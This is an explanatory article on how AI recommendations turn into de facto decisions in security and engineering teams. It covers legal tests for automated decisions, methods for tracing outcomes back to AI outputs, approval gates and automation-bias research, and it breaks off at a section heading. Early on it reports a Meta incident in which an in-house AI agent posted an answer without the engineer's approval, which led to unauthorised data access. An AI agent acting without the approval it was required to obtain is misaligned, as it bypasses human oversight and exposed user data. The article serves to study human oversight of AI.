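# How AI advice becomes the decision in engineering and security work

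## When advice counts as the decision

Many engineering and security teams use an AI system to make recommendations and a person to decide whether to accept them. The system classifies a security alert as harmless and an analyst closes the ticket. It proposes a code change and an engineer merges it, or it requests permission to run a command and somebody approves it. In practice, the recommendation can become the decision because the person has too little time or evidence to do anything except accept it, or is no longer in the habit of checking. This can happen without anyone intending it, even in a team whose written procedures require a human decision at every step.

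### The incident at Meta

In March 2026, AI advice led to a security incident at Meta. The Information, whose reporter had seen internal messages and an incident report, first reported it. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent (a language model that can use tools and carry out several steps by itself) to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. An employee then acted on the answer, and engineers gained access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this employee was the one who had asked the question.

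The data stayed open for about two hours. Futurism reported "almost two hours", while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reported "over two hours". Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson told The Verge, in comments Futurism reprinted, that the agent had only responded to a question. The spokesperson said that a disclaimer in the footer marked the post as automated, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed the employee knew this. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks".

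Most of this defence is fair. Posting without approval was an action of a kind, but a person made the change that exposed the data, and a competent check would probably have stopped it. Engadget reports that Meta's internal report mentioned further issues without specifying them, so the advice was not the only cause. But even on this account, the employee knew that the answer came from a machine and was free to ignore it, and the wrong answer still went into effect. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that sells AI safety monitoring, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output."

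### Four terms

An *advisory output* is anything an AI system produces that a person should weigh before deciding, such as a verdict, a score, a ranking, a draft, a plan or a recommended action. The *reviewer* is the person who should accept, change or reject it. The forum post at Meta was an advisory output, and the employee who acted on it was its reviewer.

A *de facto decision* is an advisory output that settles the outcome in practice, although a person is formally the one who decides.

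*Open delegation* is an explicit, recorded choice to let a system decide a class of cases within stated limits. A security team might write down that a system may close alerts about marketing emails that users have reported as suspicious, if the sender is on a known list and nobody has clicked a link. The team would also name a person to re-examine a sample of these alerts every week.

A de facto decision can be more dangerous than an openly delegated one, even if the machine does the same work and makes the same errors. A team that has delegated openly knows that no one looks at a case before it closes, so it has a reason to set limits and to search for mistakes afterwards. When a team has slid into de facto decisions, it relies on a check that isn't happening. It may even have relaxed other safeguards as a result, for instance by letting the system handle more serious alerts because "an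 analyst signs off on everything".

### How analysis can settle the choice

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens supplied the standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They distinguished four functions a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree, so a team might automate the gathering completely, the analysis mostly and the action not at all.

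For an alert about a login from an unfamiliar country, gathering means collecting the login records, device details and perhaps the employee's travel bookings. Analysis turns these into a finding, such as "the employee is travelling and using her usual laptop". The choice is between closing the alert, investigating further and disabling the account. Acting means carrying out the chosen option.

Suppose the team automates gathering and analysis and leaves the choice to an analyst. The choice often follows almost mechanically from the finding. If the system finds that the employee is travelling with her usual laptop, any analyst would close the alert. In such cases the finding determines the choice, unless the analyst can check the underlying records. Even that may not be enough, because if the system failed to collect the record of a new rule forwarding the employee's mail to an outside address,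 the analyst reads an accurate summary of incomplete evidence and has no reason to doubt it.

The person's choice matters separately from the AI's analysis when several actions remain reasonable after the analysis, or when the person can test it. An analyst who accepts that a server is compromised may still have to decide whether to shut it down during the working day, and that depends on factors the finding doesn't cover.

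Parasuraman and his co-authors also used a ten-step scale of automation. Near the middle, the machine suggests one option. One step higher, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at the next step, the person has a limited time to veto it. The scale is useful for describing what a machine has permission to do, but it doesn't measure how much difference the approval makes. If a reviewer approves everything, a system that needs approval for every action produces the same outcomes as one that acts alone and informs people afterwards.

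The same distinction explains why Meta's defence is accurate but incomplete. The agent made no technical change itself, but it supplied the analysis and apparently recommended the step that the employee carried out.

### A working test

Three questions separate advice from a de facto decision:

1. Would the outcome have changed had the output been different?
2. Did the reviewer have the evidence, time and authority to differ?
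3. Would the reviewer have noticed a wrong output?

An AI's advice is in effect the decision when the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to either of the other two is no.

A yes to the first question shows only that the output has influence. That isn't a problem in itself, since advice that never changes an outcome is useless. A no means that something else decides the case, perhaps the reviewer's own investigation or a fixed rule applied later.

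A reviewer needs evidence, time and authority to reject a system's advice. The evidence has to include more than the system's own summary, because a reviewer who sees only the summary can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. The authority has to be usable in practice. An analyst may have the formal right to overrule a verdict but have to write a justification, miss a target for closing tickets and talk to a supervisor each time she uses it.

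It is harder to establish whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong output, because she can have all the evidence and freedom she needs and still not use them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The answer can also depend on the kind of mistake. The same analyst may catch an obviously absurd recommendation to isolate every machine in a data centre but miss a real intrusion that the system has labelled benign. So it makes sense to ask this separately for each kind of output and each kind of error.

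Following good advice does not by itself fail the test. Suppose a triage tool, which sorts alerts into those that can be closed and those that need investigation, gives the right verdict on 97 of 100 alerts. A careful analyst who catches all three mistakes accepts 97 verdicts, while a colleague who reads nothing accepts all 100. Both are right to accept the 97 correct verdicts, and their records on those are identical. They differ in how they would handle a wrong verdict, and only the other three alerts show that difference. A competent reviewer will usually agree with a good tool, so high agreement alone is not evidence of either rubber-stamping or careful review.

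If the agent at Meta had given a correct answer, the outcome would almost certainly have been different. The employee did not notice that the answer was wrong. By the test above, the forum post was a de facto decision, even though a person typed the change. Meta says the employee was free to disagree and could have made other checks. Whether the employee could have acted differently is a separate question from how much responsibility they carry, which the test does not settle.

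### Where the law has drawn the line

Courts and legislators have faced a similar question about people who lose a loan, a job or a benefit after a computer scores them. Their answers differ, and each covers a different part of the test.

The leading European judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to its business customers, including banks. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

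Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court rejected SCHUFA's position, which would have put its scores outside that article. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the effect, it relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The Court held that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

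The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the score is calculated.

The CJEU's reasoning comes very close to a test of whether a different output would have changed the outcome. It did not depend on whether a loan officer had the freedom or skill to disagree. This is a demanding standard for anyone who relies on a human signature, but the ruling has limits. The Court took the facts about banks from the referring court, and its concern about a gap in protection involved three separate parties. The argument from that gap is weaker when a company's own analyst reads the output of the company's own tool, because the company can be asked to explain both. The Court also left the German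 court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

The United Kingdom has put the weight on the reviewer. New Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spelled out what it understands by this in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

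- assess the decision at a point where the review can have an actual effect on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part.

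When a team openly delegates a class of cases to a machine, checking a sample is a reasonable way to supervise it, but in the ICO's view this does not make those cases human decisions. If they have significant effects on people, they are automated decisions and the legal safeguards apply. The ICO treats a simple rule that a person sets in advance differently, giving the example of a shop that chooses which payment cards it takes and lets a machine apply the choice.

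The guidance also includes an example in which the system only advises. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, which is right if the manager actually reviews the data. However, a manager who signed every flagged warning without reading it would leave similar records. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

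California has a narrower rule. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology cover systems that process personal information and "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. To "substantially replace" it means to use an output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count a human reviewer as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The requirements apply from 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

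An earlier, much broader draft from the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that the person uses its output as a key factor. The draft would have covered a bank officer who relied heavily on a score. The final rule does not cover her if she meets the three conditions, however rarely she departs from the score. The CPPA thus moved from a test of influence, similar to the one in the SCHUFA ruling, to a test of the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority.

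The EU AI Act (2024) uses both approaches. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a finished human activity, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or doing preparatory work. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stay aware of automation bias.

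Article 14 thus comes closest to addressing whether a reviewer would notice a wrong output, but a reviewer who is aware of a bias may still miss an error. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 also changed when the high-risk duties begin. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

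### Which security uses these rules reach

Most of a technical or security team's work falls outside all of these rules. The data protection rules cover decisions about people, which ordinarily don't include a verdict on malware found on a server, a diagnosis of an outage, a software design, a code review or an agent's request to run a command. The GDPR, British and Californian tests therefore don't determine who must decide in those cases. The AI Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. None of these tests would have applied to Meta's forum post, because it answered a technical question. The exposure of user data may create other duties under privacy law, but those concern the data, not who decided.

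The rules start to matter when a security tool's output affects a particular person. Fraud control is the clearest case, and the ICO gives an automated freeze on a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. Staff monitoring can also qualify. If a tool scores employees on the risk that they will steal data, and the company disciplines or dismisses someone because of the score, the GDPR and its UK counterpart may both apply. California's rules also address employment decisions, along with those in finance, education and healthcare, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The AI Act lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and the exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply because scoring employees in this way will usually amount to profiling.

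A security purpose does not remove these duties automatically. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, which the CJEU quotes, automated decisions may be allowed for purposes including fraud monitoring and the security of a service, but only where EU or national law expressly authorises them. The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* has a separate regime for law enforcement, with similar wording on human involvement. Under that regime, an authority may skip the usual safeguards, such as informing the person, where necessary to protect an investigation or national security, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A company's own security team does not fall under the regime merely because it investigates attacks.

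Containment, meaning action to stop an attack from spreading, falls in between. Disabling an employee's account for an hour while an analyst investigates a suspicious login will rarely affect the employee as much as losing a job or a loan. Locking a customer out of a bank account for a week might, and so might suspending a contractor who is paid only for the hours she can log in. The ICO expects human involvement before the decision takes effect, but automatic containment is meant to act before anyone has looked. A British company that wants to act that quickly can openly treat the lockout as an automated decision. It then has to tell the people affected and give them a way to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

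## Tracing how an output reaches the outcome

A team can find its de facto decisions by starting from the outcome of each closed case and working backwards through the records to the AI's output. It can't rely on written procedures for this, because they describe who is supposed to decide.

### The backward trace

The trace begins with a plain statement of what happened, such as "the alert closed as benign" or "the server had no patch on 9 May". The investigator finds the event that directly produced that outcome, then the event before it, and continues back to the material the AI system received. At each step there are three questions to ask:

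1. Who could have changed the result at this point?
2. What had they seen by then?
3. What would have happened had nobody acted?

People tend to skip the last question because logs mostly record actions. But if a case would have ended the same way if nobody had acted, a default produced the outcome. The investigator then has to find out whether anyone considered departing from that default.

A few dozen cases, drawn at random from each kind of outcome, are enough to start with. The sample should include cases in which nothing happened, such as alerts that a filter suppressed and patches that are still waiting. It should not come only from the ticketing system, because that would leave out alerts that never became tickets.

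*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for tracing how an AI's output reaches the outcome. It describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the university's systems for signs of attack. Two doctoral researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant called the Companion, which queries the SOC's data sources and drafts a report on each alert. For 108 tickets, the researchers compared the Companion's transcript with the report the analyst eventually filed. They coded what the analyst had kept, added, removed or reversed, and which verdicts the Companion and the analyst had reached. After settling the codes on 30 tickets, two researchers coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of the individual judgements, so other teams could probably apply the method consistently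 too. The transcript and report can't show what an analyst read or thought before filing, so someone has to ask the analyst about that while the case is still fresh.

### Six routes from output to outcome

An AI system can settle a case before anybody opens it, by removing it from view or ranking it so low that nobody reaches it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this kind. A filter passes or suppresses each alert before it reaches the analysts' queue, and a ranking model orders the alerts that pass. The survey keeps the filter's verdict separate from the analyst's and defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no one made a decision. A team's logs need the same separation, because if a filter and an analyst both set an alert's status to "closed", nobody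 can calculate that rate afterwards. Cases settled this way appear as alerts in the detection system with no counterpart in the queue, or as queue entries that no one ever opened. If analysts open the top 40 alerts each day and never the 41st, the ranking determines which ones they investigate. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because only a small part of the research the survey reviews comes from working security operations centers.

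When nobody acts, the system's default decides the outcome. A user's report may close automatically once a tool has labeled it benign, or a code change may merge after 24 hours without an objection. The log then shows that a service account (an account used by software) changed the status, often after exactly the same interval. Defaults can also be social. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director told them that the AI's recommendation was the starting point, and added, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." The equivalent in a ticketing system is a form that requires a reason for overriding the AI but not for accepting its advice, so the records explain only the overrides.

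Whatever a reviewer leaves in an AI's draft becomes the official account, and a manager or auditor who reads it later will take it for the analyst's own finding. AI drafts are attractive because reports take time to write. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff's views on language models, said that analysts spend a significant amount of time filling in templates and writing summaries. A team can detect AI wording in filed reports by comparing them with the drafts, but it needs a baseline. When analysts at the university SOC ignored the draft text, their reports still scored about 50% on the researchers' similarity measure, because both texts named the same addresses and hosts. Even a high score doesn't prove that the analyst accepted the AI's judgement. Analysts there often kept the evidence and deleted the recommended action, and sometimes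 they deleted the AI's stated uncertainty.

That uncertainty can also be lost when one system passes a score to another. An AI tool might output "low risk, provided the server is internal" to a system whose field only has room for "low". Public vulnerability data shows how much can depend on one such field, whether or not AI produced the score. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would no longer routinely issue its own severity score for a vulnerability when the organisation that registered it had already supplied one. Many entries will therefore rely mainly on that organisation's score, and the organisation may be the product's vendor, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*. A patching tool that reads the score has no second assessment to compare it with. A team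 can spot this problem in its own logs by looking for decisions whose only input is a field written by another system, with no link to the evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every decision record include the full chain of people and systems that delegated the action, because the last actor's name doesn't show where the action started.

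Past outputs can become precedent. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a system that generates recommendations from earlier ticket resolutions and analyst guidelines, which it keeps in a searchable store. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, covers a similar tool that uses past cases to write executable steps for fixing a problem. If an analyst accepts a wrong closure in January, the system may retrieve it in June as an example of how the team handles such alerts, and the next analyst may take the resemblance for independent confirmation. The same can happen when somebody copies an AI's advice into a runbook (written instructions for handling a type of incident) or into the system's prompt. Prompts can also carry human choices into later cases. At the university SOC, they specified when the Companion should abandon a line of inquiry, so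 one person's choice applied to every later ticket run under that prompt.

An error can spread through precedent in these designs, but to find out how often it does, a team needs to know which past cases the system retrieved. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, would log the sources and versions behind each retrieval and each version of the system's stored memory. A reviewer could then open the retrieved cases and see whether a person had investigated them or merely accepted an earlier output.

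Finally, targets for speed and volume encourage people to accept AI advice. Agreeing with the AI takes seconds and disagreeing may take half an hour, so someone judged on closed tickets has a reason to agree. The nearest experimental evidence comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants' average reliance on AI advice, measured by how far they moved towards it, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The increase was modest, and the experiment tested a time limit rather than a workplace target. If targets have this effect on a team, its records would show acceptance rising when the queue is long or a shift is ending. Timestamps need careful interpretation, though. At the university SOC, the time between loading a ticket and closing it ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days because it included interruptions. A very short interval can therefore rule out careful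 reading, but a long one doesn't prove it.

### Does advice gain authority over time?

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement" once a system routinely delivers proposals that fit a manager's schedule and come with a plausible justification. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds that outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the system doesn't hold authority as a person in a role would. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern organisations in general and aren't based on observations of a team over time.

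The university study did observe a team over time, and use of the Companion grew quickly, from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows dependence on the tool, but analysts still changed its verdicts rather than always letting it decide. The largest shift in adoption came after the researchers attached screenshots from the original data sources to the drafts, which made the Companion's claims easier to check. The setting also favoured caution, because only experienced analysts had access, use was voluntary, and management had not officially approved the tool. Banstola and colleagues note that trust might change if management did approve it.

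The interviews by Lee and colleagues come closer to showing authority itself. In all five of their management cases, workers could follow the AI's output without explanation but had to justify departing from it. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which people still answer for outcomes they no longer fully control. But clinicians in the same study said that they made the final call and that overriding the AI was an ordinary part of their job. The difference seems to lie in how each workplace had arranged the decision. The researchers interviewed each worker at only one point in time, so the study can't show how long such an arrangement takes to form, or whether the advice had less authority at the start.

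There is also evidence that AI advice doesn't always become the decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received continuous AI advice engaged with it less and less, while experts whose AI sometimes abstained kept accepting it. An older field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), examined call workers who used a deployed screening tool that sometimes showed erroneous scores. They changed their decisions after the tool arrived but followed its recommendations only part of the time. So a team has to look at its own cases to find out whether its AI's advice routinely becomes the decision.

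### An invented example: 90 days that nobody chose

The following company and events are invented. On 3 March, an AI tool reads a notice about a flaw in a document-conversion library. The company's asset list shows one affected server, which only employees can reach, so the tool rates the flaw "low". The patch tracker reads the rating and sets a due date of 1 June, because company policy allows 90 days for low-rated flaws. On 20 April, another team opens the server to customers over the internet. An attacker breaks in on 9 May, and the incident report correctly records that the patch was not overdue.

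Starting from the unpatched server, the trace looks like this:

| Step, latest first | Who could have changed the result | What they had seen | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: the server opens to the internet | The engineer who opened it | A request from the product team, with no mention of the flaw | The old rating and deadline stay |
| From 3 March: the patch waits | The patching team | A dashboard of patches due within 14 days, which would not list this one until 18 May | The wait continues |
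| 3 March: the tracker sets the deadline | The vulnerability manager, who can shorten it | Nothing, because low ratings trigger no notice | The 90 days begin |
| 3 March: the AI tool writes "low" | The same manager, if the tool had held the rating for her | Nothing | The tracker uses the rating |
| A year earlier: the 90-day policy takes effect | The head of security | The policy, at a time when analysts assigned the ratings | The previous policy stays |

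Three of the six routes appear here. The tracker treated a score as a fact, the score set a default, and the dashboard hid the patch. The team can test how much the rating mattered by entering "high" in a copy of the tracker. If high-rated flaws have a seven-day limit, the deadline moves to 10 March. The AI's output therefore determined how long the company waited, without anyone deciding to wait.

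The head of security made part of the decision when she approved the policy, which set how long a low-rated flaw could wait. But analysts were rating the flaws then, and she never decided that an AI tool should do it. Had she approved that as well, with limits and regular sampling, it would have been an open delegation.

Real patching rules work in a similar way. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The most dangerous flaws have a three-day deadline, and agencies may leave some low-risk ones until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CyberScoop lists four factors that raise the priority: the affected system is publicly exposed, an attacker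 can fully automate the exploit, the flaw lets an attacker take control, or there is evidence of real attacks. The directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA encourages others to adopt similar policies, as Inside Privacy reports. Such rules are a sensible way to spend limited effort, but they make the classification matter more, and a system's public exposure can change long after somebody has classified the flaw.

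In the invented case, the best point for a human decision was between the rating and the deadline. The vulnerability manager might well have agreed to wait, since the server was internal on 3 March, but she could have attached a condition. Her record might have read: "3 March, 14:10. Checked the firewall rules: no access from outside. No known attacks. Considered patching tonight, but it would interrupt payroll. Wait for the May maintenance window. Reopen if the server becomes reachable from the internet."

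With her name attached, this entry would be good evidence that a person made the decision, because it shows that someone with the authority to shorten the deadline looked at evidence beyond the rating, considered an alternative and gave a reason before the wait began. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) proposes similar requirements for high-risk actions: reviewers should see the alternative options, and the system should log their decisions with times and credentials. A "reviewed by" field that the tracker fills in automatically would be no evidence that anyone decided, and a reason drafted by the AI tool would be weak evidence. Even the manager's own note can't show that she would have noticed a wrong rating.

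### Gates between query, evidence and action

In some designs, software holds an AI's output at a gate until it meets certain conditions, and only then can it take effect. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) applies this to threat hunting, in which analysts search logs for attackers that alerts have missed. The analyst describes a suspicion, and the AI drafts a search plan that it can't execute. The system fits the plan to an approved query template. A separate program, the broker, then checks permissions, the time range, the number of rows and any sensitive fields, and it approves, modifies, rejects or escalates the query. Queries that pass run over a read-only connection, and the analyst receives the evidence separately from the AI's interpretation. Isolating a machine or disabling an account falls outside this process and needs its own controls.

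Each stage leaves a record, including the material the AI retrieved, the assumptions behind the query, the broker's reason and the recommendations the analyst rejected. Someone tracing a bad outcome could therefore tell whether the AI planned badly, the broker let through something it should have stopped, or the process didn't suit the work. De La Cruz and colleagues have a plan for testing this design but claim no evidence that it improves a working SOC.

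Other proposals put conditions on the evidence itself. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), each rule lists the types of evidence it requires. If any type is missing, the case goes to review, however many other documents there are. A score helps determine whether an item is acceptable as evidence, but it can't authorise an action. In the invented example, such a rule could require a current record of whether the server was reachable from the internet. Without one, the "low" rating would go to a person and the 90 days would not begin. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by requiring independent confirmation that the real-world conditions for a consequential action hold.

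An approval gate also needs a suitable default for when nobody responds. In *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a risky action stays in a "pending approval" state, which survives a restart, until a person confirms it. Waiting is safe when the action is deleting a database, but it would leave a server open to attack if the action were an urgent patch.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) takes a different approach and turns the AI's influence into an explicit number. The system combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated source:

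result = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α ranges from 0, where the team ignores the AI, to 1, where the team delegates fully to it. If the AI suggested a 90-day patch deadline, the reference was 14 days, and α was 0.25, the deadline would be 33 days. The formula suits quantities such as deadlines better than choices such as whether to disable an account. It helps with tracing because the team has to write down how much the AI's advice counts.

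Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, tested a gate between AI recommendations and changes to a security policy, though only in simulation. The policy has three states, Monitor, Alert and Enforce, and an AI recommendation can't change the state by itself. The system first checks identity, evidence and whether the rules permit the change. Afterwards it verifies that the change took effect everywhere and, if not, tries to restore the previous state. Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scenarios with this procedure and with a scripted imitation of human operators. They scored both from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted criteria: whether the records allowed someone to reconstruct the change, whether they linked it to an actor and evidence, whether they were complete, and whether any necessary rollback finished within a minute. The gated procedure averaged 0.972, and the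 scripted operators averaged 0.720.

Agbedo and Qu interpret this result cautiously. No real operators took part, and the connections to security products were simulated. The scoring rules also differed between the two procedures, which may explain part of the gap. In one scenario the gate refused a change and left no audit entry, a serious omission because refusals are the clearest sign that a gate works. The accountability score required little more than an actor's name and a pointer to evidence, both of which a reviewer who approves everything unread would supply.

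## Why reviewers accept wrong advice

A log can record that a reviewer approved a wrong recommendation, but it rarely records why. Part of the reason is automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. Several mechanisms can produce it, and a team may be affected by one without the others.

### Commission and omission errors

An analyst makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, such as isolating a healthy server because a tool labeled it compromised. She makes an omission error when she overlooks an intrusion because the tool raised no alert. A wrong "benign" verdict has features of both, because the analyst follows wrong advice when she closes the alert and misses an attack as a result.

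*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the concept of automation bias comes from aviation research. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996, and in 1999 they and Mark Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others watched the instruments unaided. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants who used it missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. The unaided participants were better at monitoring.

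Most recent experiments test only commission errors, which are easier to stage. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing omission. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients described in written cases, who could each have up to three conditions. For one group, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, and clinicians first had to confirm that they understood it. They still failed to give a needed treatment more often than clinicians working without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a weak sign that the patient did not have the condition.

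### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. In their new estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who had first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would typically end up near 30%.

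Moving halfway towards an independent adviser's estimate can be sensible, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although by less. For one kind of DNA sequencing, it matters whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI's answer on whether the sample met that threshold. Of these switches, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

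The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A team whose decisions depend on a threshold could therefore see better estimates overall and still make some worse decisions. The experiment had no group that estimated twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult task.

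People seem to rely more on an AI's recommendation if they see it before they have formed a view, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). Many triage tools put the AI's verdict at the top of the ticket, so the analyst sees it before any evidence.

### The cost of disagreeing and the cost of checking

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of making it more work to disagree with an AI than to agree. They had 2,784 paid online workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves so they could control the errors. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to type the right figure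 whenever they marked one incorrect.

Those participants corrected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. However, the extra effort did not make people less accurate overall. Participants who had to type corrections scored 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The typing requirement made people more willing to accept any figure, so they also rejected fewer correct ones. This change in the kind of error can still be serious for a security team, because a missed intrusion usually does more harm than a needless investigation.

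Disagreeing takes effort because the reviewer has to type a number. Checking the advice also takes effort, and she has to do it before she knows whether she disagrees. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

In the annotation experiment, participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they needed to understand the reporting rules to see. They spent about the same time on tables with wrong figures as on tables with correct ones.

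### Vigilance when errors are rare

As a tool becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

One reason may be that reviewers rarely see a benefit from checking. Suppose an analyst handles 60 alerts a day, the triage tool gets one verdict in 300 wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. If she checks everything, she spends 25 hours a week and finds about one error. This may be worthwhile for the company if the error conceals an intrusion. But the analyst has to do the checking every day, and on most days she finds no errors.

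A short run of good answers is probably not enough to make people stop checking. Beck and colleagues started some participants with three correct figures and others with three wrong ones, and this made no difference to how they handled the remaining seven.

Researchers need plenty of errors to measure, so recent experiments rarely use a tool that is usually right. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and half of the AI-assisted cases in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from a set in which the AI had made potentially harmful predictions. No SOC would keep a tool that was wrong this often. Reviewers who rarely see errors may well catch a smaller share of them than these participants did.

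### Explanations that look like evidence

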